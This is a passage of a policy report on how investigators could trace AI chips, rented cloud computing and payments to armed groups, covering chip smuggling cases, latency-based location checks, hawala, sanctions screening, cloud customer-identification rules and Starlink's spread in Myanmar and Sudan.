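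A letter from Senator Tom Cotton's office, based on press reports, describes near-empty Megaspeed offices in Malaysia and Singapore, and a Malaysian data centre where American officials found export-controlled chips still in their boxes. Cotton sponsored the main bill on chip tracking, so he has a political interest in the case, but an inspector could check these details.

None of this proves that the missing chips are in China. Some could have been in transit, in storage or at a site that nobody had counted. If Megaspeed moved servers from Malaysia to Indonesia, customs data from both countries might count the same machines twice. The company may have been waiting to install the boxed chips or preparing to ship them elsewhere. An inspector could find out which by returning a month later with the same list of serial numbers.

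Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports that Reuters examined documents recording $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts involving Nvidia equipment in 2024 and 2025, almost three times the value of the known imports. But a contract may cover rented equipment or equipment that never arrived, and the documents don't establish that anything went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

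Officials from the United States and Singapore inspected Megaspeed on site in 2025 and interviewed its chief executive at the time. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that June. Both countries' investigations were still open on 24 November 2026, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026).

Physical inspection is slow and expensive, so Avellar recommends keeping it for high-risk exports, and notes that the US Bureau of Industry and Security has a small budget and outdated technology for the job. An auditor can instead direct someone through the building on a live video call. This costs less, but the auditor must trust that the video is real and that the camera is in the right building.

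### Asking the chip where it is

Location verification is a technical check, after a sale, of where a chip is. The most promising version measures how long the chip takes to answer a message:

1. A "landmark" server, whose location the investigator knows and trusts, sends a message to the chip over the internet.
2. The chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, so that another device can't easily answer in its place.
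3. The landmark server measures the round trip and calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. It is probably much closer, since cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay. Radio links can be faster than fibre, so a cautious investigator could use the speed of light in a vacuum instead, which gives a limit of 1,500 kilometres.

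A quick reply can rule out distant places, but a slow one doesn't prove that the chip has moved. Suppose a company in Thailand has bought a server and the landmark is in Bangkok. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen, about 1,700 kilometres away. A reply after 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from a building in Bangkok with a bad connection.

The same 10-millisecond reply would not rule out Pangsang, the headquarters of the United Wa State Army in Myanmar, which is about 950 kilometres from Bangkok. Landmarks near the border would help. A reply within 1 millisecond to a server in the northern Thai city of Chiang Mai would put the chip no more than 150 kilometres away, even on the cautious calculation. That would rule out Pangsang, which is more than twice as far from Chiang Mai. An investigator tracing chips to an armed group may therefore need landmarks in places where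 an investigator interested only in China wouldn't put them.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that locating chips by timing is much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and suggests combining it with a central registry of chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of data centres.

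CSET's 2026 study, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared five ways of checking a chip's location: in-person inspection, mail inspection, video inspection, inventory software, and geolocation (including timing and GPS). They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only in-person inspection and timing-based geolocation passed. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, in-person inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing-based geolocation.

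Feldgoise told Tavenner that timing still has serious limitations and that inspections are a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. Avellar notes that timing reveals little while chips are being shipped or stored. Timing also works only if the chip is online and responds. A chip that stops responding may be broken, switched off, in a warehouse or in the wrong hands, so a missing response justifies only a visit to the registered owner.

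The cost seems modest. According to Transformer, IAPS estimated in 2025 that the software update would cost less than $1 million. It also estimated that 100 to 500 landmark servers would be needed, at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher figure is less than 3% of the $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2027, though the bureau would also have to pay people to follow up the alerts.

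### Nvidia, its critics and the Chip Security Act

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, Transformer reported. Reuters reported the same year that Nvidia had said publicly it couldn't track its chips after selling them. But independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, who said that much of the technology needed to track the chips was already in them.

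Nvidia has since built optional software that uses signal delay to indicate which country a chip is in, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. It announced the tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, it said that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it. Radar Digital reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and lets customers verify their equipment for American audits. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

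MIT Technology Review reported on 12 November, in *Nvidia privately confirmed it could track chips to fight smuggling*, that Nvidia had said more in private than in public about its ability to track chips. According to Newsroom America's summary of the article, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him that of course they could meet the proposed tracking requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

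The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed those requirements in March 2026 as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection looks much weaker now that Nvidia is requiring some customers to use its own tool. Another objection is that foreign buyers may distrust hardware that reports its location to a US manufacturer, and some could turn to competitors such as China's Huawei. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips.

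Tech Policy Press published a different criticism, that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A chip in Singapore may be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The criticism is correct, and investigators need account records to identify remote users. But location still matters when they suspect that someone has carried the machine away.

The Chip Security Act, which Cotton and a bipartisan House group introduced in May 2025, would make some of this a legal requirement. It was one of three chip measures that Congress was considering for the annual defence bill, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). The chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed all three on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval needed to attach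 them to the bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). As of 4 December the act was not yet law.

According to Faisal, the act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced chips. CSET's researchers found that inventory tools were not secure enough, so the act's effect would depend heavily on which methods the department accepted. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips.

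### If the buyer were an armed group

Most of these methods work best against a company that handles thousands of chips. An armed group would probably want one server, or a few gaming cards from an ordinary shop. The manufacturer might see no unusual order, and Nvidia's new requirement for cloud companies wouldn't cover a small trader who had never rented out computing power.

Checking whether a buyer still has the chips is much easier when the purchase is small. Auditing Megaspeed meant accounting for about 136,000 chips in more than one country, but an investigator can ask a trader who bought a single server to show it. If he says he sold it, he should be able to name the buyer, and the investigator can ask that person the same question. When investigators suspect someone of supplying an armed group, they should therefore visit the last known owner before starting a long analysis of trade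 data.

The group might also buy an older machine second-hand. A company that replaces its servers may sell the old ones to a dealer, who may split them up and resell the parts. The manufacturer's records would still list the first owner, but that sale could be five years old, and that owner might not know where the server went next. Dealers' invoices and repair requests would be more useful than the original sales record. Location checks would be less likely to work, since the A100 predates the security features that Nvidia's software relies on. A registry of the kind IAPS suggests would help if it recorded resales as well as first sales.

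If a state bought the server for its proxy, the paperwork might contain no false statements. A ministry could import the machine openly or take it from a government data centre, and the state's own customs service would be unlikely to investigate. Russia's reported purchases through India suggest that a state under export controls can still obtain large numbers of AI chips, although there is no public evidence that it has passed any to an armed group. Investigators could search the state's procurement documents, as C4ADS did in China, and note the models and suppliers. If someone later captured a server from the proxy, its serial number might match one of those deliveries.

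The last part of the journey could be the hardest to trace. A server might arrive legally in Thailand, Pakistan or Senegal, with accurate papers, and then cross a land border in a pickup. The final customs entry would show a lawful import, and the stated owner might insist that the server was still in use. A stock count would show that the server was missing, but not where it had gone.

The methods that worked on the opium roads become useful again at this point. An investigator could interview drivers and traders on a smuggling route, as Mansfield did, and ask them about computer equipment, generators and the technicians who install them. A driver who carried a 130-kilogram server might remember it, even if he didn't know what it was for, because servers are a less common cargo on such roads than sacks of opium.

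## Following the payments

An intermediary who buys a server for an armed group usually wants to be repaid, so there may be a record of the payment even if nobody recorded the server's final delivery. If the money went through a bank, the bank has a record of who sent it and when. In Afghanistan and neighbouring countries, the money may well have gone by hawala, in which case the best record is probably a money dealer's ledger.

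### How a hawala transfer works

Suppose a man in Dubai wants to pay a trader in Kandahar $10,000. The amounts in this example are invented.

1. The man gives a dealer in Dubai $10,000 in cash plus a small commission. The dealer gives him a code, which he passes on to the trader.
2. The Dubai dealer sends the amount and the code to a dealer he trusts in Kandahar.
3. The trader shows the Kandahar dealer the code and collects $10,000 from the dealer's own cash. No money has crossed a border, but the Dubai dealer now owes the Kandahar dealer $10,000.
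4. Over the next few weeks, customers in Kandahar send $7,000 to people in Dubai. The Dubai dealer pays them, which cuts his debt to $3,000.
5. The Dubai dealer then settles the $3,000. He can send cash, make a bank transfer or ship $3,000 worth of tyres for the Kandahar dealer to sell.

Hawala differs from other money transfer businesses because dealers settle through trade, cash and debts that cancel out over time, according to FATF's *The role of Hawala and other similar service providers in money laundering*. FATF, the Financial Action Task Force, is the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Researchers interviewed 113 dealers for UNODC's *The Hawala System*. These dealers most often settled through transfers in the opposite direction, as in step 4, and next most often through bank transfers.

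An investigator who finds only the final bank transfer or the tyres will see $3,000, an amount that no customer paid. He needs at least one dealer's books to find the $10,000.

### What the dealers write down

Dealers have to keep records because they owe each other money. Most of the dealers UNODC interviewed kept both a paper ledger and a digital record. Licensed dealers usually asked customers for identity documents, while unlicensed ones required only a name and a contact number. Someone tracing access to AI could still ask a provider whether that number also belongs to a chatbot account.

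Ledgers are hard to interpret without the dealer's help. In October 2011, American and Afghan troops detained a Kandahar dealer called Haji Agha Jan and questioned him about handwritten ledgers going back 18 years. He told a journalist writing for Roads & Kingdoms that he sent money but not Taliban money, and said, "It doesn't have 'Taliban' written on the money." The troops released him after 25 days but, by his account, kept about $24,000 and four gold necklaces.

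Investigators have sometimes linked a specific payment to an armed group. Faisal Shahzad, who tried to bomb Times Square in May 2010, admitted that associates of the Pakistani Taliban had arranged for him to receive cash in the United States that April. The FBI arrested a Long Island man named Younis, who pleaded guilty to running an unlicensed money transfer business, according to a FATF case summary reproduced by FSRC, a financial regulator in St Kitts and Nevis. Prosecutors could convict Younis of this offence without proving he knew what the cash was for.

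### New Ansari and the Taliban's bankers

Afghan investigators raided the New Ansari Money Exchange in Kabul in January 2010, with close American help. They estimated that its couriers had taken as much as $2.78 billion out of the country since 2007, according to *Corruption in Conflict* (2016), a study by SIGAR, the US government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction. A year after the raid, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the exchange and 15 associated people and businesses.

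According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Designates New Ansari Money Exchange*, New Ansari sent money to two subsidiaries in Dubai, which passed it on through American and international banks. One courier allegedly moved $94 million from Afghanistan to Dubai in December 2009 and January 2010, or at least $1.5 million a day. The Treasury also named two trafficking organisations whose money the network had laundered. One belonged to Haji Juma Khan, the trafficker from Nimroz who had worked with Taliban leaders.

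The published evidence connects New Ansari to the Taliban only indirectly. Investigators suspected it of moving money for insurgents, officials and traffickers, but the Treasury named no armed group as a customer in its announcement. Juma Khan also had suppliers, partners and relatives to pay, so money that New Ansari moved for him did not necessarily go to the Taliban.

The courts never settled the matter either. According to SIGAR, a wiretap recorded Mohammad Zia Salehi, an aide to President Hamid Karzai, asking for a bribe to obstruct the investigation. Afghan police arrested Salehi in July 2010, but Karzai ordered his release within hours, and prosecutors eventually dropped the case.

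In 2012 the Treasury made a more direct accusation against two other money exchanges. According to Dawn, the Treasury said that until 2011 Taliban leaders had preferred to use one of them, the Haji Khairullah Haji Sattar Money Exchange, to send money to their commanders in Afghanistan. Long War Journal's *US Treasury targets money exchanges, owners, for funding Taliban* reports that the Treasury also accused the owners of donating money.

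Haji Khairullah denied any connection with the Taliban or heroin. The American file on him was classified, and an Afghan intelligence officer told the journalist from Roads & Kingdoms that he had suspicions but no evidence of his own. When Afghanistan's financial intelligence unit froze Khairullah's bank accounts, it found only $20,000. An anonymous source said he had seen Khairullah visit the compound of the Taliban's founder, Mullah Omar, about 20 times when the movement was in power. That account is evidence of an old friendship, but the transfers the Treasury described took place a decade later.

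### Who owned the Wa army's companies

In Myanmar, American investigators relied more on company ownership. In January 2005, prosecutors unsealed charges against eight leaders of the United Wa State Army. The Drug Enforcement Administration's *Eight High-Ranking Leaders Of Southeast Asia's Largest Narcotics Trafficking Organization Indicted* (2005) explains that the agency had obtained the group's own documents, which established each man's position. The prosecutors alleged that these leaders controlled and financed the Hong Pang Group, a holding company with affiliates in jewellery, communications, farming and construction. They asked the court for $103 million and all of Hong Pang's assets.

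That November, the Treasury put sanctions on 11 people and 16 companies in Thailand that it linked to Wei Hsueh-kang, one of the indicted commanders. *U.S. Links 11 Individuals, 16 Companies to Burma Drug Syndicate* (2005) reproduces the announcement. The main figures included one of Wei's wives and her brother, who allegedly acted for him and the Wa army through front companies. The Treasury also listed several of their relatives. Thai authorities had already raided many of the companies while investigating Wei for money laundering.

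The US Treasury added another 26 people and 17 companies in 2008. Its chart of the network, *WEI Hsueh Kang United Wa State Army Financial Network* (2008), shows Hong Pang's mining, textile and livestock companies alongside an airline in Burma, a hotel in China's Yunnan province and jewellery firms in Hong Kong.

If the ownership claims are right, they make a closer connection than anything published about New Ansari, because the same man was both a senior commander and the person behind the companies. But the published documents don't show money moving from a particular drug sale into a company, or from a company into weapons for the Wa army. Some of the profits may simply have made Wei and his relatives rich. None of the eight leaders appears to have stood trial in the United States, so no American court has tested the evidence against them.

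In *US freezes assets of Burmese drug cartel*, Mungpi reports that a Wa official, speaking anonymously, said the group had banned opium and drug production in 2005 but acknowledged that Wa officials had supervised both before then. The official said Burmese army officers had also been involved in trafficking, and thought it was biased to blame only the Wa when the raw materials came from neighbouring countries such as China and Thailand.

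An investigator looking into a company that has bought AI servers could likewise search for the directors' spouses and in-laws as well as the directors. Addresses are less reliable. Weng (2008) cites a source in the Wa army who said its leaders had changed their business addresses in the border town of Tachilek because they expected the 2008 sanctions.

Armed groups may also control the banks that hold the records. The US Treasury said in 2003 that groups such as the Wa army controlled two Burmese banks, Myanmar Mayflower Bank and Asia Wealth Bank. In a case like that, investigators would be safer requesting records from the foreign banks that handled the two banks' international payments.

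### The money in the chip cases

The payments in the known chip cases are easier to follow because they went through banks. In the Florida case, where a supposed property company was the buyer on paper, prosecutors allege that Chinese companies wired the conspirators nearly $3.9 million. In Operation Gatekeeper, investigators found that Alan Hao Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China.

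A bank employee who compared such payments with a company's stated business could have asked why Chinese firms were sending millions to a property company. But a bank doesn't see what the money buys. If all $3.9 million paid for the 400 A100s in the Florida case, each chip cost about $9,750, a plausible price for an older chip. The money could also have covered other orders. To find out, an investigator would have to match the transfers' dates and amounts with the invoices and shipping papers.

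An armed group would probably pay for its server through a trader, so the group's name is unlikely to be on the transfer. The investigator would have to find out how a small trader came to have $227,000. A large cash deposit shortly before the purchase would be one clue. If the trader got the money by hawala, the hawala dealer might remember it, because the largest single transfer that UNODC's interviewees reported handling was $200,000.

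The group may not pay anyone. Afghan traffickers supplied the Taliban with pickup trucks in place of money, and a trafficker could buy a server for an armed group in the same way. The money trail would then end with the trafficker, and the investigator would need a witness or a message to show who the server was for.

### Why the amounts say little about AI accounts

A server is expensive enough that the payment might attract attention, but a chatbot subscription generally costs between about $20 and a few hundred dollars a month. American banks have long had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and twenty fighters with $20 monthly subscriptions would spend only $4,800 in a year. A bank that lowered its threshold far enough to notice them would also flag millions of students and office workers.

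Hawala dealers are no more likely to notice. They told UNODC's researchers about transfers as small as $50, and small transfers don't usually make them suspicious. Renting an eight-chip server for three days might cost one or two thousand dollars, which is still an ordinary sum for a small business.

Investigators can learn more by looking for a card, wallet or payer that several accounts share. Suppose soldiers find a billing email for a chatbot on a captured phone. The provider can look up the account, see which card pays for it and search for other accounts that use the same card. If six accounts use it, the investigator has five new leads, even though each account costs only $20 a month. If the user subscribed through a phone's app store, the investigator may have to ask the store's operator for the card details instead.

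Nigeria's financial intelligence unit has also followed connections between people. *Inside Boko Haram's Wallet* (Minko, 2025) cites a report that the unit linked a payment agent and nine other people to a terrorist leader. Some of them ran ordinary businesses, such as phone shops and pharmacies, whose payments would not have stood out by size alone.

A shared card is only a reason to look further, because parents pay for their children and employers for their staff, and a card that pays for 3,000 accounts probably belongs to a reseller. The provider should check whether the accounts also share something else, such as a device or a recovery phone number. When supporters split the cost of a subscription, as Moonshot's researchers saw on Telegram, the provider sees only the one who pays. The payer's bank or mobile money records might show several small payments from the others just before each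 bill.

A payer can also have accounts with several AI companies, and each company sees only the accounts it holds. Similarly, *Financial flows*, a report on money from Afghan opiates, found no global system for warning countries or businesses about the professionals who managed traffickers' assets. An AI company that closes an account over terrorism could at least preserve the payment details, so that police can ask other companies about the same card.

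There is little research on how armed groups pay for AI. Most work on AI and terrorist financing is about whether AI could help groups raise or hide money. One example is Blazakis's *Terrorist Financing in the Age of Large Language Models*, which RUSI, a London think tank, published in February 2026. Blazakis asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for Hamas fundraising material and for help laundering drug money in a novel, and all three refused. He found few confirmed public cases of AI being used to finance terrorism. He also points out that real fundraisers would be more likely to pose as a charity than to mention Hamas.

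### Cryptocurrency and mobile money

Some armed groups hold money in cryptocurrency. Insight Monitor's *Innovation at the Margins, but Continuity at the Core* (2026) reviews the February 2026 report by the UN team that monitors al-Qaeda and Islamic State. The team reported that the Allied Democratic Forces, an Islamic State affiliate in central Africa, use satellite internet to convert cryptocurrency into ordinary currency, partly through mobile money apps. They can do this even in remote bush without phone coverage. Most of the groups still rely mainly on taxation, extortion and smuggling for income.

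Mobile money lets people store and send money through a phone account, usually by depositing and withdrawing cash at local shops that act as agents. The operator normally records the phone numbers, amounts, times and agents involved. If the money began as cryptocurrency, an investigator would want to find the exchange or trader that converted it, since they dealt with both the digital wallet and the phone account.

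How much the investigator can see also depends on the currency. Bitcoin transactions are public, so anyone who knows a group's address can see what it received and where it sent the money next. If some of it went to an exchange that checks identities, the exchange may be able to name the customer. Monero hides the sender, recipient and amount, so the investigator may need a seized device or someone willing to talk.

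Arrests can cut off a group's money even when investigators can't trace it. The UN team reported that Islamic State's Afghan branch lost access to about $100,000 in Monero after several people were arrested. The group then changed the Monero code in its propaganda and added a Bitcoin address, which gave investigators a public record to watch.

The same branch has also used hawala. According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Designates Key Financial Facilitator for the Islamic State's Afghanistan Branch* (2021), Ismatullah Khalozai ran a hawala business in Turkey for two years to fund the branch's operations. Hawala dealers increasingly use digital tools. FATF (2026) reports that some arrange transfers over encrypted messaging apps and settle their debts in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value. A single payment may leave part of its trail in a dealer's ledger and part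 on a public blockchain.

### The case against screening everyone

Misuse of informal transfers is common. More than 80% of the jurisdictions that answered FATF counted underground banking and hawala among the main channels for professional money laundering. But screening every customer against sanctions lists is a poor way for banks and AI companies to find a few small payments among millions, even though they often have to do it for large payments.

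Suppose a bank has a million customers, ten of whom work for a listed group. Its check catches all ten and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. The bank then has about 5,010 people to investigate, of whom 5,000 have done nothing wrong. If it blocks them all while it investigates, it cuts off 500 innocent customers for every real match.

The names on the sanctions lists make such mistakes likely. OFAC's *New Ansari Network* (2011), a chart from the Treasury office that runs the lists, includes a Haji Mohammad Khan born in 1980. Mohammad and Khan are common names, and Haji is a common title for someone who has made the pilgrimage to Mecca. The chart also gives his passport number, but that doesn't help a company that knows only a customer's name and birth year. The Wa army chart gives one man's birth year as "1940 or 1942" and lists no birth date for several others.

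Transliteration and aliases add to the problem. The Wa financier Ho Chun Ting is also listed as Aik Haw, Aung Hein, Aik Ho and Hsiao Ho. A strict search will miss variants like these, and loosening it will flag more unrelated people. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* lets users choose how close a match must be, but the office doesn't recommend a setting and warns that the tool does not replace proper checks.

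People who depend on informal transfers have the most to lose. UNODC found that customers overwhelmingly use hawala for lawful purposes, including sending money to relatives. According to the Central Bank of the UAE's *Overview of Hawala activity* (2021), hawala developed partly to serve people who couldn't afford high transfer charges. Refugees may have no other way to transfer money. After the United States put sanctions on Khairullah, a man at his Kabul shop said customers were grabbing him by the collar and demanding their cash. Most of them presumably had no connection with the Taliban.

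An AI company could do similar harm if it refused every customer in Mali or Afghanistan, or everyone who paid with mobile money. It would lock out students, doctors and aid workers, and still miss a sympathiser who pays with a German bank card. Checking which other accounts share a payer with a known account affects far fewer people, but someone has to find that first account.

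## Tracing rented computing through customer checks and provider records

When an armed group rents chips, investigators can turn to the cloud provider, which holds a contract, a payment record, the network addresses the customer connected from and a log of which chips the customer used and when. They have no customs declaration to search or server to capture, because nothing has to cross a border. There is no public case of an armed group renting advanced chips, so the best guides are proposals for checking cloud customers and the history of Starlink, a remote service that has reached armed groups.

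### What the provider can see

Suppose police find the network address of a rented server on a laptop captured from an armed group. If they also know roughly when the group used the server, the provider can look up which customer was renting it then. The contract and the payment card might belong to a web design firm in Dubai, while the connections came from northern Mali. That wouldn't prove anything, because the firm could have a client or an employee there, but police could ask the firm who was connecting from Mali.

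Providers know much less about what their customers are doing. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, explain that providers bill by the chip-hour, so they know how much computing each customer uses. Privacy terms generally stop them from looking at the work itself, and some sell "confidential" computing, which makes looking technically impossible. The number of chips and how they are connected can suggest whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, but not whether a translation model is being used by a militia or a newspaper.

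### From the account to the owner and the reseller

Customer identification means checking who a customer is and who stands behind the account. Banks have long had to do this, and Janet Egan and Lennart Heim adapted the banks' rules for cloud providers. Their proposed check would go roughly like this:

1. When a company opens an account, it gives its name, registered address, directors, tax number and proof of incorporation.
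2. The provider compares these details with government registries.
3. The company names its beneficial owners, with their birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. American rules for banks and company registration have counted anyone who owns at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it.
4. The provider checks all these names against sanctions and export control lists, and asks where the company's money comes from if this isn't clear.
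5. The company explains in general terms what it wants the computing for. If it plans to rent the chips on to others, the provider asks who they are.
6. The provider watches for changes, such as a customer who suddenly uses far more computing than the stated project needs.
7. It keeps records of the customers it refuses as well as those it accepts.

A trace would probably stop most often at a reseller. If a provider rents 1,000 chips to a reseller, which rents eight of them to a trading company, the provider's books show one customer with 1,000 chips. Only the reseller knows about the trading company, and may have recorded just an email address and a card number. As in arms tracing, the trace could end at any company that kept no records.

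The January 2026 rule on chips for China and Macau gives officials part of this information in advance. Applicants must list the customers who will use the chips remotely, according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. If an investigator later found someone else using those chips, the list would show that the applicant had not declared that user.

### What American rules require

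For years, US export rules hardly applied to rented computing. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to an opinion that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014. The bureau held that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company that was not allowed to buy them. Renting to a listed terrorist organisation was still prohibited, because the ban on material support covers services.

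In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making American cloud providers identify their foreign customers. The proposal drew on executive orders from 2021 and 2023, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It also covered foreign resellers, and the bureau named "facilitation of terrorism" among the risks that such checks address. Providers would have had to report foreigners who trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks, but the identity checks were a duty on all American providers, according to a summary in the National Law Review, so they would have applied even to a customer renting eight chips.

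This proposal would have been the most useful American one for tracing an armed group, but it appears never to have been finalized. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. In the 2021 order, he had already directed the Commerce Department to require identity checks.

Congress is considering a broader change. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let the Bureau of Industry and Security require licences for remote access to controlled goods, as it does for exports. In principle, the bureau could then extend its ban on supplying listed armed groups to cover chips they rent. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. In mid-November, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block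 China from indirect access* (2026) still reported only that the House had passed it. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

The Cloud Security Act, a smaller bill introduced in June, would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

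Without waiting for Congress, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted the supply of advanced chips in an interim rule of 19 November 2026. The rule covers data centres that rent out a lot of computing to companies with headquarters in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from those places. The bureau can apply this to data centres abroad because they need American chips. Data centres that were already renting to such companies have 90 days to get a licence to continue.

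The embargoed countries have long included Afghanistan, Myanmar and Sudan as well as China, so the rule could cover a front company in Kabul if it rented enough computing. It would not cover a front company in Dubai with a local owner on paper, unless the data centre discovered who controlled it.

### Eight chips for a month

An armed group that wanted to adapt a model might rent eight H100s for 30 days. That is 8 × 24 × 30 = 5,760 chip-hours, which would cost $17,280 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. The table compares this rental with thresholds from three American proposals and rules.

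| Threshold | What it was meant to catch | Eight H100s for 30 days | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computing used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million (Egan and Heim, 2023) | Developers of the most capable models | $17,280 | 0.03% |
| 10²⁶ operations (a January 2025 rule, since rescinded) | The weights of the largest closed models | At most 2 × 10²² operations | 0.02% |
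| 12 million units of "total processing performance" (the November 2026 rule) | Data centres serving companies from embargoed countries | About 126,000 units | 1% |

The first comparison uses cost as a rough substitute for computation. Computing has become cheaper since OpenAI trained GPT-4, so the true share is somewhat higher, but even triple the estimate would be only 0.1%.

The second threshold, 10²⁶ operations, comes from a rule on exporting model weights, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the format commonly used for training, and 30 days have about 2.6 million seconds. Eight chips running constantly at that speed would do about 2 × 10²² operations in a month and need about 400 years to reach the threshold.

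Total processing performance measures how fast chips can work, so a longer rental doesn't increase it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold of 12 million units applies to chips in one data centre or spread over several that work together. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so a customer would need about 760 of them, or 95 eight-chip servers, to exceed the threshold.

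Egan and Heim admit that their scheme would miss some dangerous users. They argue that a threshold low enough to catch every AI model would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful, and they would leave smaller threats to measures such as intelligence monitoring. Their scheme also excludes computing used to run finished models, which is probably what an armed group would mostly want.

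Those are sensible choices for a scheme meant to find the next GPT-4. Egan and Heim expected customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, and suggested warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of it. An armed group would not trigger even the first warning. To notice one, a provider would need a warning sign unrelated to the amount of computing used, such as a sanctioned director or a payer with no apparent connection to the customer.

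### How Starlink reached armed groups

Starlink is SpaceX's satellite internet service. A customer needs a dish, called a terminal, and a subscription. Traders can carry the terminal into a country where SpaceX doesn't sell it, but it works only while SpaceX provides the connection. The registered subscriber may therefore be far from the people using the service, as can happen with a rented server.

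In Myanmar, thousands of Starlink terminals ended up in compounds near the Thai border where criminal gangs run online scams. Starlink had no licence to operate in the country, according to a summary of Ars Technica's *SpaceX disables 2,500 Starlink terminals allegedly used by Asian scam centers* (2025). Thailand had blocked cross-border internet connections earlier that year, and the news agency AFP then found that the compounds were installing Starlink receivers in large numbers.

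KK Park, one of the best-known compounds, stands on land controlled by the Karen National Army, a militia that used to be one of the Burmese army's border guard forces. The US Treasury sanctioned the militia in May 2025, accusing it of leasing land to scam operators and selling them electricity. The gangs probably used most of the terminals, while the militia made money as their landlord and protector. An investigator who traced a terminal to KK Park would have found a business that paid an armed group, but not necessarily the group's own equipment.

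SpaceX announced in October 2025 that it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected scam centres. Lauren Dreyer, a vice-president at Starlink, said the company had "proactively identified" them. But The Record's *SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds* reports that politicians and others had already called for action, and that it was unclear when the terminals went offline. Outsiders can't tell whether SpaceX found the terminals before reporters did.

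SpaceX could have noticed the terminals early. It has to know roughly where a terminal is to connect it to a satellite, and it has an identification number, an account and a payment record for each one. Hundreds of terminals close together in a country where it had no licence should have stood out. A cloud provider would usually find this harder, because a customer's network address is a less reliable guide to location.

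SpaceX could also disable more terminals remotely than soldiers could seize on the ground. When Myanmar's army raided KK Park that month, it seized 30 terminals, a small fraction of the thousands that independent analysts had counted there, according to eNCA's *SpaceX says 'disabled' 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar scam centres*. SpaceX can disable terminals one by one or block a whole area. Dreyer's phrase "in the vicinity of" suggests that SpaceX chose the terminals at least partly by location, so it may have cut off some neighbours too. There appears to be no public count of other people who lost service.

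Reports in 2024 described Starlink terminals reaching the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army. Starlink had no licence in Sudan, and traders brought in terminals that had been bought and registered abroad. The name on an account could therefore belong to someone who had never been to Sudan. SpaceX could still see that a terminal was being used outside the country where it was registered, but many lawful travellers use theirs that way too.

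Civilians in Sudan needed the same connections. After most mobile networks failed in February 2024, families used Starlink to receive money through banking apps, and some fighters charged them for access. SpaceX warned that on 30 April it would end service in countries where Starlink was not licensed. Aid organisations objected that this would cut off relief work, and people in Sudan kept using Starlink after that date. Disabling a fighter's terminal might therefore have disconnected a whole neighbourhood. Rented chips are less likely to be shared in this way, unless the account belongs to a reseller.

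### Privacy and cost

Customer checks are expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, but they argue that a cloud scheme with a high threshold would affect only a few large customers and a few rich providers. That answers the concern about cost for their proposal, but not for a scheme meant to find armed groups, which would have to cover small customers and small providers.

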